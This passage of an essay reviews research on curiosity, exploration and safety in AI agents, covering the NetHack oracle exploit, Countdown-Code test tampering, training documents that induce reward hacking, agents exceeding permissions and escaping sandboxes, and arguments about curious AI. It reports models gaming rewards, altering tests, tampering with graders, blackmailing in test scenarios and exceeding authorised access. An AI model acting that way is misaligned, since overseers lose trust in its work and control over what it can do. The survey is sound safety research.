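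The Motif paper calls this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards produce misaligned behaviour when optimised together, though each produces aligned behaviour when optimised alone. This seems to overstate a little how well aligned the task reward is. An agent trained only on that reward found neither the oracle nor the trick, so it was harmless mainly because it was ineffective. The success check was already flawed, and Motif's reward gave the agent enough skill and direction to reach the flaw. If so, combining rewards may not be essential, and anything else that helped the agent survive and try the right things could have had the same effect.

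The same knowledge could also lead to the intended solution. When Klissarov and colleagues required the agent to stand next to the oracle without hallucinating, Motif agents still solved the task, though less often. Rewording Llama 2's prompt worked even with the loophole open. The new prompt meant nearly the same as the old one, but included instructions to comment on uncertainty and to pick the message most likely to show improvement. Agents trained on the resulting reward learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the task of maximising the game score, so a designer who tested both prompts there would not have learned that the wording could matter elsewhere.

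This result comes from one task in one game and depended on the wording of a prompt. Klissarov and colleagues had also changed the game so that agents could eat any item they carried, which may have made the trick easier to learn. Eating a poisonous corpse in NetHack also causes no harm outside the game. The experiment shows that prior knowledge can lead an agent to a bad solution that novelty bonuses miss, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens.

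The NetHack result gives some reason to doubt that better models would avoid the problem. Agents succeeded at the oracle task much more consistently with the largest version of Llama 2 than with the two smaller ones. If they used the same trick, which seems likely under the original prompt, the more knowledgeable model made the exploit more reliable. The problem also occurs outside NetHack. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple safety tests, for language models and finds that they exploit flawed rewards.

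### Must a pretrained agent stumble on tampering?

The agents in NetHack had to hallucinate the oracle once by chance before the task reward could teach them to do it again. An agent built on a language model might not need such an accident. Suppose a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever its actions make them smile. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot learn to take over the button until it has somehow caused a press itself. In a forum discussion of this scenario, one participant objected that a pretrained model needs no exploration to predict that pressing the button brings more reward than doing what people want. Even GPT-3, an early language model, would give that answer if asked. Such a model's training data include research and fiction about reward tampering, or interfering with the process that produces the reward. The model only has to match its own situation to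 those accounts.

The reply in that discussion was that knowing a fact is different from being motivated by it. People know their brains have reward centres, but few care mainly about stimulating them. Likewise, a model could explain exactly how to tamper with its reward and have no tendency to do it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests how often models reward hack, which means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured. On identical tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3 did this in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did it in 13.9%. The two models should have learned much the same facts in pretraining, so the difference probably comes mostly from the later training. However, this is only one family of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against generalising from it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026)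 separates a model's ability to predict what an evaluator will accept from its use of that ability. In its coding tasks, visible hacking appeared only in models that measurably had the ability, but safety behaviour could partly suppress the hacking. Knowledge of the evaluator therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for this kind of hacking.

Defenders of the original argument can accept all of this. A language model chooses actions much as it predicts text. If it gives some probability to being in a story about an AI that seizes the button, it also gives some probability to the next action in that story. Once it takes that action during training, it receives the reward and becomes more likely to repeat the action. The model therefore does not need to want the reward at first. *Reward button alignment* argues that a future AI trained with such a button would need few repetitions to learn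 that nothing satisfies it unless somebody presses the button.

Researchers still disagree about how often knowledge alone leads a model to try an exploit, and whether that is often enough for training to reinforce the exploit.

### How often a model has to try

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many attempts it takes. They trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems while a second language model judged its answers. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics at all. For each type of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it can be expected to earn in one training step:

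$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,a.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step (256), $p$ is the chance that the model gives this type of answer, and $a$ is the chance that the judge accepts it.

Before any special preparation, the model gave empty answers of the types studied in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the model would have earned such a reward only about once every 36 steps. In the main runs where exploitation took hold, the model had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the type of answer it came to exploit. At the natural rate, collecting 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps, but the runs lasted 300. Consistent with this, models that had not been given examples exploited nothing.

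Lyu and colleagues next raised $p$ by mixing empty answers into the model's earlier training, with each type making up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. The model then exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, it first exploited the type with the highest exposure, whereas the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right type in only 6. The model did not exploit the judge on easy problems, where it earned many rewards by answering correctly, so an accepted empty answer gave it less of an advantage.

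So a loophole can remain open for a whole training run without causing harm, as long as the model hardly ever tries it. A novelty bonus could weaken this protection by giving a model with prior knowledge of an exploit an extra incentive to try it. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and their model was small, but their formula shows what such a test should measure.

A model can also pick up the tendency by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles inside a small program with an automatic test. The models could also change the program and the test, so they could pass by cheating. When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at arithmetic.

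They then took models that had not learned to cheat and trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated after this stage, so a check at that point would have found little wrong. During the reinforcement learning that followed, most of the larger models learned to exploit the test within 100 steps. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

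The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always altered the test. A smaller model that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone altered the puzzle instead. This comparison involves different models, but it suggests that prior examples can direct an agent to a particular exploit as well as make it more willing to cheat.

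### Reading about exploits without seeing one

Training on examples of cheating teaches a model how to cheat, but it also gives the model practice at cheating. The forum argument is about models that have only read descriptions of cheating. Hu, Wright and colleagues came closer to testing that case in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, where they trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set of documents described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said Claude never did it.

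In the largest model, the first set of documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the second lowered it to 3.5%. Both sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference. The difference came from how the documents portrayed Claude, which supports the reply that a model can know about an exploit without being inclined to use it.

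But even the documents about a well-behaved Claude raised the share of responses in which the largest model reasoned about how to get reward, from 0.5% to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues think this is partly because some of those documents argued that following the user's intentions is the best way to maximise reward.

The more serious effects were small. In a test where models could tamper with the code that graded them, the model trained on the first set tried to do so in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set. Realistic further training reduced tampering to zero or nearly zero. But in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking, models trained on the first set became more reward-seeking than the others, although all the models had shown very little reward-seeking beforehand. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they used far more text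 on the subject than a model's training data would normally contain.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, examined both how fast a model learns to hack and what else it learns while doing so. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could earn the reward by exploiting those tests.

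In nearly every run with the documents, the model learned to hack within 10 to 15 steps, which was faster and more reliable than without them. Jose and Stastny attribute this to both the factual knowledge and the favourable attitude in the documents, but their experiment cannot separate the two. It also doesn't show that the documents helped the model discover exploits unaided, because the prompt included hints about the exploits in every run.

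The documents also failed to limit the model's other misaligned behaviour. Jose and Stastny tested for misalignment with scenarios in which, for example, the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. On a combined score where higher is worse, runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and hacking runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Yet when asked, the model trained on the documents described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. By contrast, stating in the prompt during training that hacking was acceptable kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to hack.

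Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, and that the documents strengthened this link. If they are right, what a model has learned about an exploit can affect how it behaves elsewhere after using it. The model was already somewhat more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. This increase was mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the gap between the two groups of hacking models remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out.

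## How competence changes the reach and cost of exploration

A flawed test or a dangerous command can do harm only if the agent reaches it, and agents differ greatly in how much of an unfamiliar environment they discover.

### What agents find when told to explore

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this by putting language models in three text-based environments for up to 100 steps, with no task except to explore and learn as much as possible. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents open drawers and handle objects. In ScienceWorld, they heat, mix and measure materials. In TextCraft, they gather resources and combine them using recipes they have to discover.

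For each environment, a program extracted a list of checkpoints from the game's internal data. The list included places to visit, objects to find and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. An action counts only if the agent carries it out successfully. For a run $\tau$ and checkpoints $c_1,\dots,c_M$, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage is

$$\text{ECC}(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[c_i\in\tau],$$

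where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the agent covered the checkpoint and 0 if it did not. An agent that covers 30 of 40 checkpoints scores 75%.

| Model | Average coverage | Steps used in ScienceWorld | Coverage in ScienceWorld | Effect of its notes on another model's task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 63.4 | 32.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 87.8 | 29.3% | −2.2 points |
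| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 97.5 | 33.7% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 50.8 | 38.7% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | 97.8 | 89.3% | +8.6 points |

Persistence explains part of the difference, since the weaker models often stopped early or went in circles. But Llama and Claude both used about 98 steps in ScienceWorld, and Claude still covered more than 2.5 times as much.

For the last column, each model summarised what it had found, and Ye and colleagues gave the summary to Qwen3-4B before it attempted tasks in the same environment. Summaries from the weaker explorers made Qwen3-4B slightly worse at the tasks, while Claude's helped it considerably. So besides visiting more of the environments, Claude had learned something useful about them.

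### Premature exploitation

In reinforcement learning, an agent exploits when it uses what it already knows and explores when it tries to find out more. Ye and colleagues use the term "premature exploitation" for acting on prior knowledge before collecting enough information about the current environment. The players who walked straight to the princess in Dubey and colleagues' game made this mistake.

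Training that rewards only completed tasks made the problem worse, reducing average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one run, a task-trained agent in a bedroom with four drawers looked around once and declared that it was done. It described a generic household in its report and acknowledged that it still needed to explore. A second agent, which had also been trained to explore, spent 49 steps in the same room, covered 87% of the checkpoints, and discovered by trial that it could hold only one object at a time. The first agent correctly reported the same rule from prior knowledge, without testing it, but could not name any of the objects in the drawers.

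Ye and colleagues trained agents to explore by mixing one exploration run, rewarded for coverage, with every five task runs. On failed tasks, 7.5% of these agents' actions sought information, compared with 1.0% for agents trained only on tasks. The agents trained to explore also repeated actions less often (24.9% versus 63.4%) and recovered from errors more often (20.1% versus 0%). For Qwen3-4B, the combined training raised average task success from 73.9% to 77.2%, or to 79.5% when the agent could explore before starting.

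The coverage reward resembles an exploration bonus given once for each item on a list, and like that bonus, it does not depend on whether an action is harmful. Smashing a mug would earn as much as opening a drawer if both were on the list.

The prompt that Ye and colleagues used for exploration asks agents to keep track of which actions are reversible, but it also tells them not to rely on prior knowledge. An agent that thinks it knows what an action does should still "execute it and observe the actual result". This is sensible in a simulated bedroom, but on a company's server it would mean learning that a command is irreversible by running it, as an agent without prior knowledge has to. So an instruction to explore thoroughly can remove the protection that pretraining was supposed to provide.

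Ye and colleagues warn that agents that are better at discovering tools and rules could interact with their environments in unexpected ways. For practical use, they recommend permission controls, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions.

Their experiments cannot show whether better explorers are more dangerous, because none of the three environments contains serious harm for Claude to run into or avoid. The agents also explored because they were prompted to, so Claude's high coverage is evidence that it can explore and will do so on request, but not that it has a novelty drive.

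### Do stronger models explore more?

Several other studies have found that language models explore too little, and general ability has not always helped. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution to a hidden problem. In one task, the solutions lie along the branches of a tree. Some branches give good rewards at first and then hardly improve, while others start low and end high. With 48 queries, GPT-5 reached 63% of the highest possible reward. The much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 91%, and a simple program that picked branches partly at random reached 96%. On the other two tasks, GPT-5 did far better than Qwen3-4B but still worse than simple programs.

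The models' usual mistake was committing early to a mediocre solution. When JafariRaviz and colleagues split the 48 queries on the tree task into four separate attempts, GPT-5's reward rose to 94%, even though they prove that splitting cannot help an ideal searcher. They ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, so it might have done better with more. But more reasoning doesn't always help, since it lowered GPT-5 mini's reward on this task from 64% to 54%.

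Agents also commit early when choosing whom to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents that had to delegate 50 times to one of two peers settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) describes the same habit in simple betting problems, particularly when the prompt didn't explicitly ask agents to explore. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find an item that a user was referring to, and between 70% and 92% of the stronger models' failures happened before the agent had come across the right item. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes this sort of failure to developers usually optimising agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible.

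Early results suggested that stronger models would explore better. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan and Xie (2025) used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did not. The other models mostly chose combinations whose results were uncertain, while people also considered which elements would open up further possibilities. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) also reports that more advanced models explored better, though even these failed to improve their strategy as results came in.

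The largest change came in 2026, on the small games introduced in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The games have no instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. In March, the best models scored below 1%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra in the standard setup. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the same setup, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored as high as 99.9% when it could also use OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning between moves.

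Models still explore poorly in some settings. The ARC games are deterministic, so a player can learn a lot from a single try. In October, *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested five models on simulated laboratory work, where a good reading may be luck and the agent must decide whether to repeat a measurement or test something new. Three models spent most of their budget on repeats. On one set of problems, another model trusted single readings too readily, and all five made worse final choices than a basic scripted strategy. Practice may not fix such habits. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models improved when they played the same complex game repeatedly.

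Under-exploration has a safety advantage because an agent that sticks to a few familiar actions enters few new states. As models lose this habit, they can reach more new states. But competence can also shorten a search. With OpenAI's memory system, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards.

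That argument holds only if the agent stops once it reaches its goal, and a novelty drive gives it no reason to stop. It also requires a skilled agent's actions to be about as hazardous as a less skilled agent's. If they can do more damage, taking half as many may not reduce the harm.

### Progress and harm in the same games

A few experiments measure both how far agents get and how much harm they do. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) ran models on 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, for up to 500 steps each. It measured progress by the share of essential milestones an agent reached, and harm by adding up the severity of every action the agent took that people had labelled as morally harmful. Each model played once without help and once with the games' official hint booklets, which give cryptic clues rather than full solutions.

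| Model | Progress, no hints | Progress, with hints | Harm, no hints | Harm, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| Average of the 12 models in the main results | 23.1% | 46.3% | 17.7 | 19.6 |

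Models could make more progress without doing more harm. Without hints, GPT-5 made three times as much progress as GPT-OSS 120B and had a lower harm score, while Grok 4 got about as far as o3 but did over 60% more harm.

The hints are a closer test of the effect of knowledge, because the model stays the same. They doubled average progress, and harm per point of progress fell by about 45%. Total harm still rose by about 11%, because the extra progress outweighed the lower rate of harm. It rose for nine of the twelve models.

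This is a mild version of what the more pessimistic hypothesis predicts, but it isn't strong evidence for that hypothesis. Each game was run only once per condition, so some of the differences may be noise. The hints were specific to these games, and some may have led agents to puzzles they could solve only by doing something harmful. The agents could also return to any earlier point in the game, so nothing they did was permanent.

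Later models differ just as much. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that combines the TextQuests harm score with five other tests. In late 2025, Google's new Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in capability but ninth in safety, while Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second in capability and first in safety.

Comparisons within a family of models show no consistent trend either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) concludes that greater capability amplifies whichever consideration dominates the model's plan. A more capable model can be better at gaming a performance target or at seeing why it shouldn't. In one scenario, an agent had to recommend tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever while staying within a cost target. The larger model recognised a possible surgical emergency,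 ordered a scan and accepted the bad cost score.

### Three invented agents

The total harm from exploring is roughly the number of new states $N$, times the share $s$ of them that are harmful, times the average cost $c$ of a harmful state:

$$H=N\,s\,c.$$

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Agent | New states | Harmful share | Cost per harmful state | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
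| Blind | 1,000 | 5% | 1 | 50 |
| Informed | 200 | 1% | 1 | 2 |
| Informed and more competent | 2,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 200 |

Knowledge makes the second agent 25 times less harmful than the first. Most people who argue that pretraining makes curiosity safe seem to have an agent like this in mind. The third agent chooses even more carefully, and only one in 200 of the new states it enters is harmful. But it enters ten times as many new states as the second agent, and each harmful one does much more damage, so it does four times as much harm as the first agent.

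To find the cost at which the competent agent is exactly as harmful as the blind one, we set their totals equal:

$$2{,}000\times 0.005\times c=50,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=5.$$

The competent agent does less total harm than the blind one only if each harmful state causes less than 5 units of harm. If each still causes 20, the harmful share would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.125% for the two agents to break even. To do no more harm than the informed agent, the competent agent's ten harmful states could cause at most 2 units altogether, or 0.2 each.

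Measurements give some support only to the growth in the number of states. Claude's coverage in ScienceWorld was 2.6 times Llama's, close to the twofold difference between the blind agent and the competent one. The result also depends heavily on how much more damage the average harmful state does as competence grows, which no experiment described so far has measured outside a game.

The average harm per harmful state could be difficult to measure even with a good experiment. If ten harmful states average 20 units of harm, each might cause 20, or nine might cause 1 each and the tenth 191. In the second case, developers who tested the competent agent on a random tenth of its 2,000 states would have a 90% chance of missing the worst one. If they missed it, they would probably estimate the average at 1 and the total harm at about 10. The agent would then look much safer than the blind one, even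 though it is four times as harmful.

### What makes harmful states cost more or less

A competent agent can carry out longer plans, such as a sequence of twenty correct moves that an agent choosing at random would almost never complete. Phan and colleagues found that more capable models kept making progress later into a game, which is at least consistent with this. If valuable systems tend to be behind passwords, forms and several layers of software, the states that take the longest plans to reach may also be the ones where mistakes do the most harm.

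Competent agents also succeed more often at whatever they attempt. Ye and colleagues describe a task-trained agent that had to cool a mug. It ended its run by entering the correct command five times in a row while standing too far from the fridge for it to work. If the command had been harmful, the agent's incompetence would have prevented the harm. In a hypothetical case, an unskilled agent attempts a damaging action 100 times and succeeds 2% of the time, causing 2 incidents. A skilled agent with better judgement attempts it only 10 times but succeeds 90% of the time, causing 9 incidents.

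Error recovery improved with Ye and colleagues' exploration training, and this improvement might have a similar side effect. Many error messages mean the agent made a mistake, but some mean somebody has deliberately blocked the action. An agent that has learned to try another way after every error may treat both kinds the same.

Competence can also reduce the damage from exploration, most obviously if the agent repairs what it breaks. In the invented example, the competent agent would have to undo three-quarters of the damage to bring the average from 20 to 5. This seems feasible for deleted files with a backup, but not for published messages. The agent also has to notice the damage.

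Another way to reduce the harm from exploration is to make trials reversible. Some of the ARC games include an undo action, and *TextQuests* saves the game at every step. Phan and colleagues found that models played notably better when they could go back to an earlier point, so reversibility can help an agent learn as well as limit the damage. But an agent that has practised only where it can undo everything may not have learned which actions are irreversible elsewhere.

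A sufficiently capable agent might test risky actions in a simulation that it builds itself. Astra built models of the games it was playing when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. An agent with such a model can use the simulation to predict whether a move would lead to losing to a guard before trying it in the game. As with the robot trained on generated video, this protects only against dangers that the model represents correctly, and real systems are much harder to model than a maze.

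### Skill and permissions

The third agent in the three-agent calculation is more skilled than the blind one, but part of its cost of 20 could come from working in a more important system. The table below separates the effects of skill and access, again using invented numbers, by making cost depend only on what the agent has access to. A harmful state costs 1 in a test copy of a system and 20 in the live one.

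| | Test copy | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 50 | 1,000 |
| Competent agent | 10 | 200 |

In either system, the competent agent does a fifth as much harm as the blind agent. Moving either agent from the test copy to the live system multiplies its harm by 20. The earlier comparison was between a blind agent in the test copy, with a harm of 50, and a competent agent in the live system, with a harm of 200. This made competence look dangerous, although the whole increase came from access to the live system.

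This assumption could be wrong. If the expensive damage in the live system takes a long sequence of correct actions, a blind agent will hardly ever cause it, and its total in that system would be closer to 50 than to 1,000. Skill would then account for much of the increase. If a single command can cause the damage, as in the ten-command example, the table is about right.

Skill and access tend to rise together because people give more access, such as control of a company's servers, to agents that have proved competent. A more skilled agent may therefore do more harm even if its skill makes each action safer, but this is partly because its owners chose to give it more access.

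That decision can matter a great deal even when the model is unchanged. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) compares conventional AI programs, language models that only produce text, and agents built on such models. It finds that risk rises most steeply once an agent can use tools to do things like edit files or make transactions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly notes that a small misreading by a tool-using agent can alter data or permissions. It recommends that the model only propose actions, while something outside the model authorises them.

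Restricting an agent's access need not make it less useful. Odersky, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, had agents express their intended actions as code in a programming language that tracks access to each resource. The language can guarantee, for example, that code handling classified data cannot send it anywhere. Odersky and colleagues report that this reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects, with no significant loss in task performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the broader approach of sandboxing, or limiting how an agent can directly affect the world.

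Stronger models are not consistently better at judging how much access a job requires. *FORTIS* (2026) measures how often agents use more privileges than they need. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in every setting, while Claude Opus did better than Claude Sonnet in the harder ones. Gemini Pro did better than Gemini Flash in some settings but much worse in the simplest. *FORTIS* concludes that designers cannot safely rely on a model's own reading of its instructions to limit its access.

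A more encouraging result comes from an OpenAI test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, and the test was based on one incident, so the result may not apply to other ways of exceeding an agent's authority.

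Access is a separate control only while the agent cannot extend it. Skilled agents got past their restrictions in several incidents in 2026, although ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to leave the sandbox in which it ran code. Suppose the competent agent in the table starts in the test copy but has a probability $q$ of getting into the live system before it begins exploring. Its expected harm is

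$$10(1-q)+200q=10+190q,$$

which exceeds the 50 of a blind agent confined to the test copy once $q$ is above about 21%. If a harmful state in the live system cost 200 instead of 20, a 2% chance of getting out would be enough.

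## Wanting novelty for its own sake and seeking information as a means

How likely a competent agent is to leave its test copy depends partly on why it explores. An agent that seeks information only to do its job has a reason to leave if the information it needs is outside, but no reason once it knows enough to finish. An agent that wants novelty for its own sake has a reason to leave as soon as the test copy stops being new.

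### A drive that designers might switch off

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online discussion that designers will probably make curiosity part of a future general AI's reward, because reinforcement learning in a complex environment is unlikely to succeed without it. Exploration bonuses already serve this purpose in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and he thinks animals much simpler than humans also have an innate curiosity.

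He nevertheless considers curiosity bad for safety, because an agent may satisfy it at the expense of things that people value. He imagines an AI that cares about his welfare and finds him in a burning house. If it is also curious about what people say and do when they are on fire, it has a reason to watch him instead of saving him.

Another participant thought curiosity could help here, since a rescuer should be curious enough to consider every option. Byrnes replied that this concerns whether the AI would succeed in saving him, but he was worried about whether it would try. Knowledge about fires would help the AI rescue him if it wants him to live, and would help it run a better experiment if it wants to see what happens. In the ten-command example, the agent avoids the fatal command only because it multiplies its estimate $p$ by a penalty of 50. If the command erased somebody else's machine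 and the agent assigned no penalty to that, it would run the command even with $p$ at 0.9.

Byrnes also thinks designers could plausibly switch the drive off without making an AI less capable, once the AI is intelligent enough and understands its own thinking well enough. People often seek information that doesn't interest them. He describes reading a mind-numbingly boring book, even though he was more curious about anything else, because it would help him do something he really wanted to do.

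Decision theory has a measure of how useful information is to an agent with no curiosity, the value of information:

$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a,o]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a].$$

Here $U$ is how well things turn out, $a$ is an action and $o$ is what the agent might observe. The first term is the expected result if the agent looks before choosing, and the second is the expected result if it chooses now. Suppose a robot can carry someone out through a window, which works 80% of the time, or through a hallway, which always works if it is clear and never works if it is blocked. The chance that it is clear is 60%. Without looking, the robot should choose the window. If it checks the hallway first, its chance of success is

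$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.8=0.92,$$

so the check is worth 12 percentage points. If the delay costs 2 points, a robot without any curiosity will still look. It won't look in the cellar, which has no exit, because nothing it could see there would change its choice. A robot with a bonus worth 5 points for every unfamiliar room would look in the cellar as well.

The other participant was not convinced, arguing that situations change and that an AI without curiosity might not notice a fire hose or the heat of the floor, and so might not update its decisions. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen because it might otherwise fail to protect it in some new position. AlphaZero plays chess extremely well without such a drive. It can learn that losing the queen is usually bad, or work out the consequences in a particular position. Similarly,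 if failing to look around is an obvious mistake to us, a sufficiently capable AI should recognise it too.

The analogy is persuasive about what a fully trained agent doesn't need, but AlphaZero learned from a huge number of games in which losing a queen did no harm outside the game. An agent also has to learn somewhere that exploring is useful. Smaller language models don't reliably learn this from task rewards alone, and those that Ye and colleagues also rewarded for exploring did better on the tasks. Removing the exploration reward would therefore make models like these perform worse. Byrnes's claim concerns much more capable systems, and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved high coverage when a prompt asked it to explore, which at least suggests that strong models can explore on request.

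Removing an agent's curiosity would not make all its information-seeking safe. The agent might still read private messages because they help with its task, and the value of information accounts for the harm of reading them only if the utility function $U$ does.

### Whether values filter curiosity

Removing a curiosity bonus may not remove the habits that the agent has already learned. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward is not the optimisation target. On this view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and the resulting agent need not care about the reward itself. A curiosity bonus might therefore leave an agent with a habit of trying new things, while its other values determine which things it tries.

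A participant in a discussion of the thesis illustrated it with a story that Turner accepted as plausible. An agent gets a reward whenever a human approves of its behaviour. Early in training it earns approval by being honest and kind, so training strengthens its motives for honesty and kindness. Later it becomes able to see that tricking the human would also earn a reward, and that this reward would make it more inclined to trick people. It doesn't want to become like that, so it avoids tricks. Random actions are unlikely to add up to a successful trick, and a more deliberate explorer would use its own values to decide what is worth exploring.

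The participant who wrote the story was unsure about it because trying new things in case they are good is a useful habit in a complicated environment. Training should therefore strengthen the habit, which might lead the agent to try manipulating people. The reply was that the habit would become more selective. When people notice that an experiment has changed their values for the worse, they probably experience this as a bad outcome and learn to avoid similar experiments. This might explain why somebody can be curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

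The person who gave this reply was not very confident that it applies to AI, and another participant asked whether the mechanism might be specific to humans. A commenter on *when is reward ever the optimization target* also disputes the underlying thesis, arguing that training can produce a policy that contains its own reinforcement-learning algorithm, which may optimise the reward after all.

Even if the filter does develop in artificial agents, it is less secure when novelty is part of the reward. Suppose trying something new earns a bonus of 1, and the task reward falls by $c$ if it goes badly, for a net reward of $1-c$. If $c$ is 3, the net reward is $-2$, and training makes the agent more selective. But if the task reward doesn't measure the harm, $c$ is 0, and the agent gets the full bonus for an experiment it should have avoided. Training then strengthens whatever led to the experiment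 and weakens the filter.

This can happen only if the agent tries the harmful thing, so strong values might protect it, just as a loophole stays harmless while a model hardly ever tries it. But under a count-based bonus, that protection weakens as permitted options lose their novelty. In an invented example, the odds that an agent picks a forbidden option over a permitted one are $e^d$, where $d$ is how much more attractive the forbidden option is. Reluctance lowers the forbidden option's attractiveness by 8, and novelty adds 3 to any option the agent has not tried. While both options are new, the odds are $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000. Once the permitted option is familiar, only the forbidden one gets the bonus, and the odds rise to $e^{3-8}=e^{-5}$, or about 1 in 150. Across 10,000 such choices, the agent would pick the forbidden option about 67 times instead of 3.

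An innate drive and a filter may be able to coexist, since human curiosity also seems to be built in and very few people commit crimes out of curiosity. Many people are curious about crime, but they satisfy that curiosity by reading about it. An agent can satisfy a novelty drive in this way only if the bonus is for learning something rather than for visiting new states.

### The claim that a curious AI would preserve humanity

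Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safeguard when he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that such an AI could switch to the opposite morality.

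The blogger Scott Alexander sympathised with the worry about whose morality to use, but in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) he argued that the plan wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. He compared a curious AI's interest in humans to scientists' interest in fruit flies, which rarely benefits the flies. The AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and study the rest in simulation for efficiency. Even if it did find human flourishing interesting, it would eventually learn enough and turn to something else.

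The last point follows directly if the AI's reward is learning progress. If $e_n$ is its prediction error about some subject after $n$ rounds of study, its total reward over $N$ rounds is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}(e_n-e_{n+1})=e_0-e_N,$$

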